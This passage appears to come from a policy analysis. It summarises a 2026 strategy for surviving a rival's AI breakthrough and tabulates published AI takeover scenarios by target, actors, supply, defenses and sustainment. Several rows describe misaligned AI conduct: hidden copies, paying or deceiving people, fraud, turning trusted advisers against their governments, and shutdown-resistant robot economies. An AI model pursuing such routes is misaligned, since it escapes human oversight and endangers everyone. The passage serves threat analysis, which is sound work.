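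*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive a rival's breakthrough instead of relying entirely on being first. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive an attack made striking first less attractive. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. This would help most against a cyberattack or a foreign state with a temporary lead, and much less against nanotechnology that killed everyone at once. If the attacker were an AI that the government already trusted, extra data centres might give it more computers to use.

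The table compares the scenarios on the five questions, with an AI-enabled coup added.

| Scenario | What the attacker must destroy or control | Who or what carries it out | Supply | Defenders' response | What keeps the AI running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's nanotechnology | Everyone, at once | Self-copying machines | Sunlight and air | None, unless someone notices early | The same machines |
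| RAND's cyber weapon | A rival's means of cyber retaliation | A state's AI | Software flaws and network access | Repairs, backups, disconnected systems, other weapons | The state's economy |
| Karnofsky's headquarters | Enough military force to defeat everyone else | AI copies, human allies, robots | Money the AIs earn, rented servers | Shutting down known data centres | Property and factories the AIs control |
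| AI 2027, race ending | A company and two governments, then everyone | Trusted AI advisers, then robots and drones | The defenders' own economies | Warnings that leaders ignore | A robot economy |
| Sable | Rival AI projects and people's independence | Hidden copies, people it pays or deceives | Remote work, fraud, crime | Medical research that relies on AI | Survivors who need its treatments |
| Aschenbrenner's leading state | A rival's armed forces, including nuclear weapons | Armed forces with superintelligence | Automated factories | Early attack, decoys, nuclear threats | The state's economy |
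| AI-enabled coup | A government and its armed forces | A few people with loyal AIs | The state's own resources | Audits, legal limits, shared access to AI | A working economy under new rulers |
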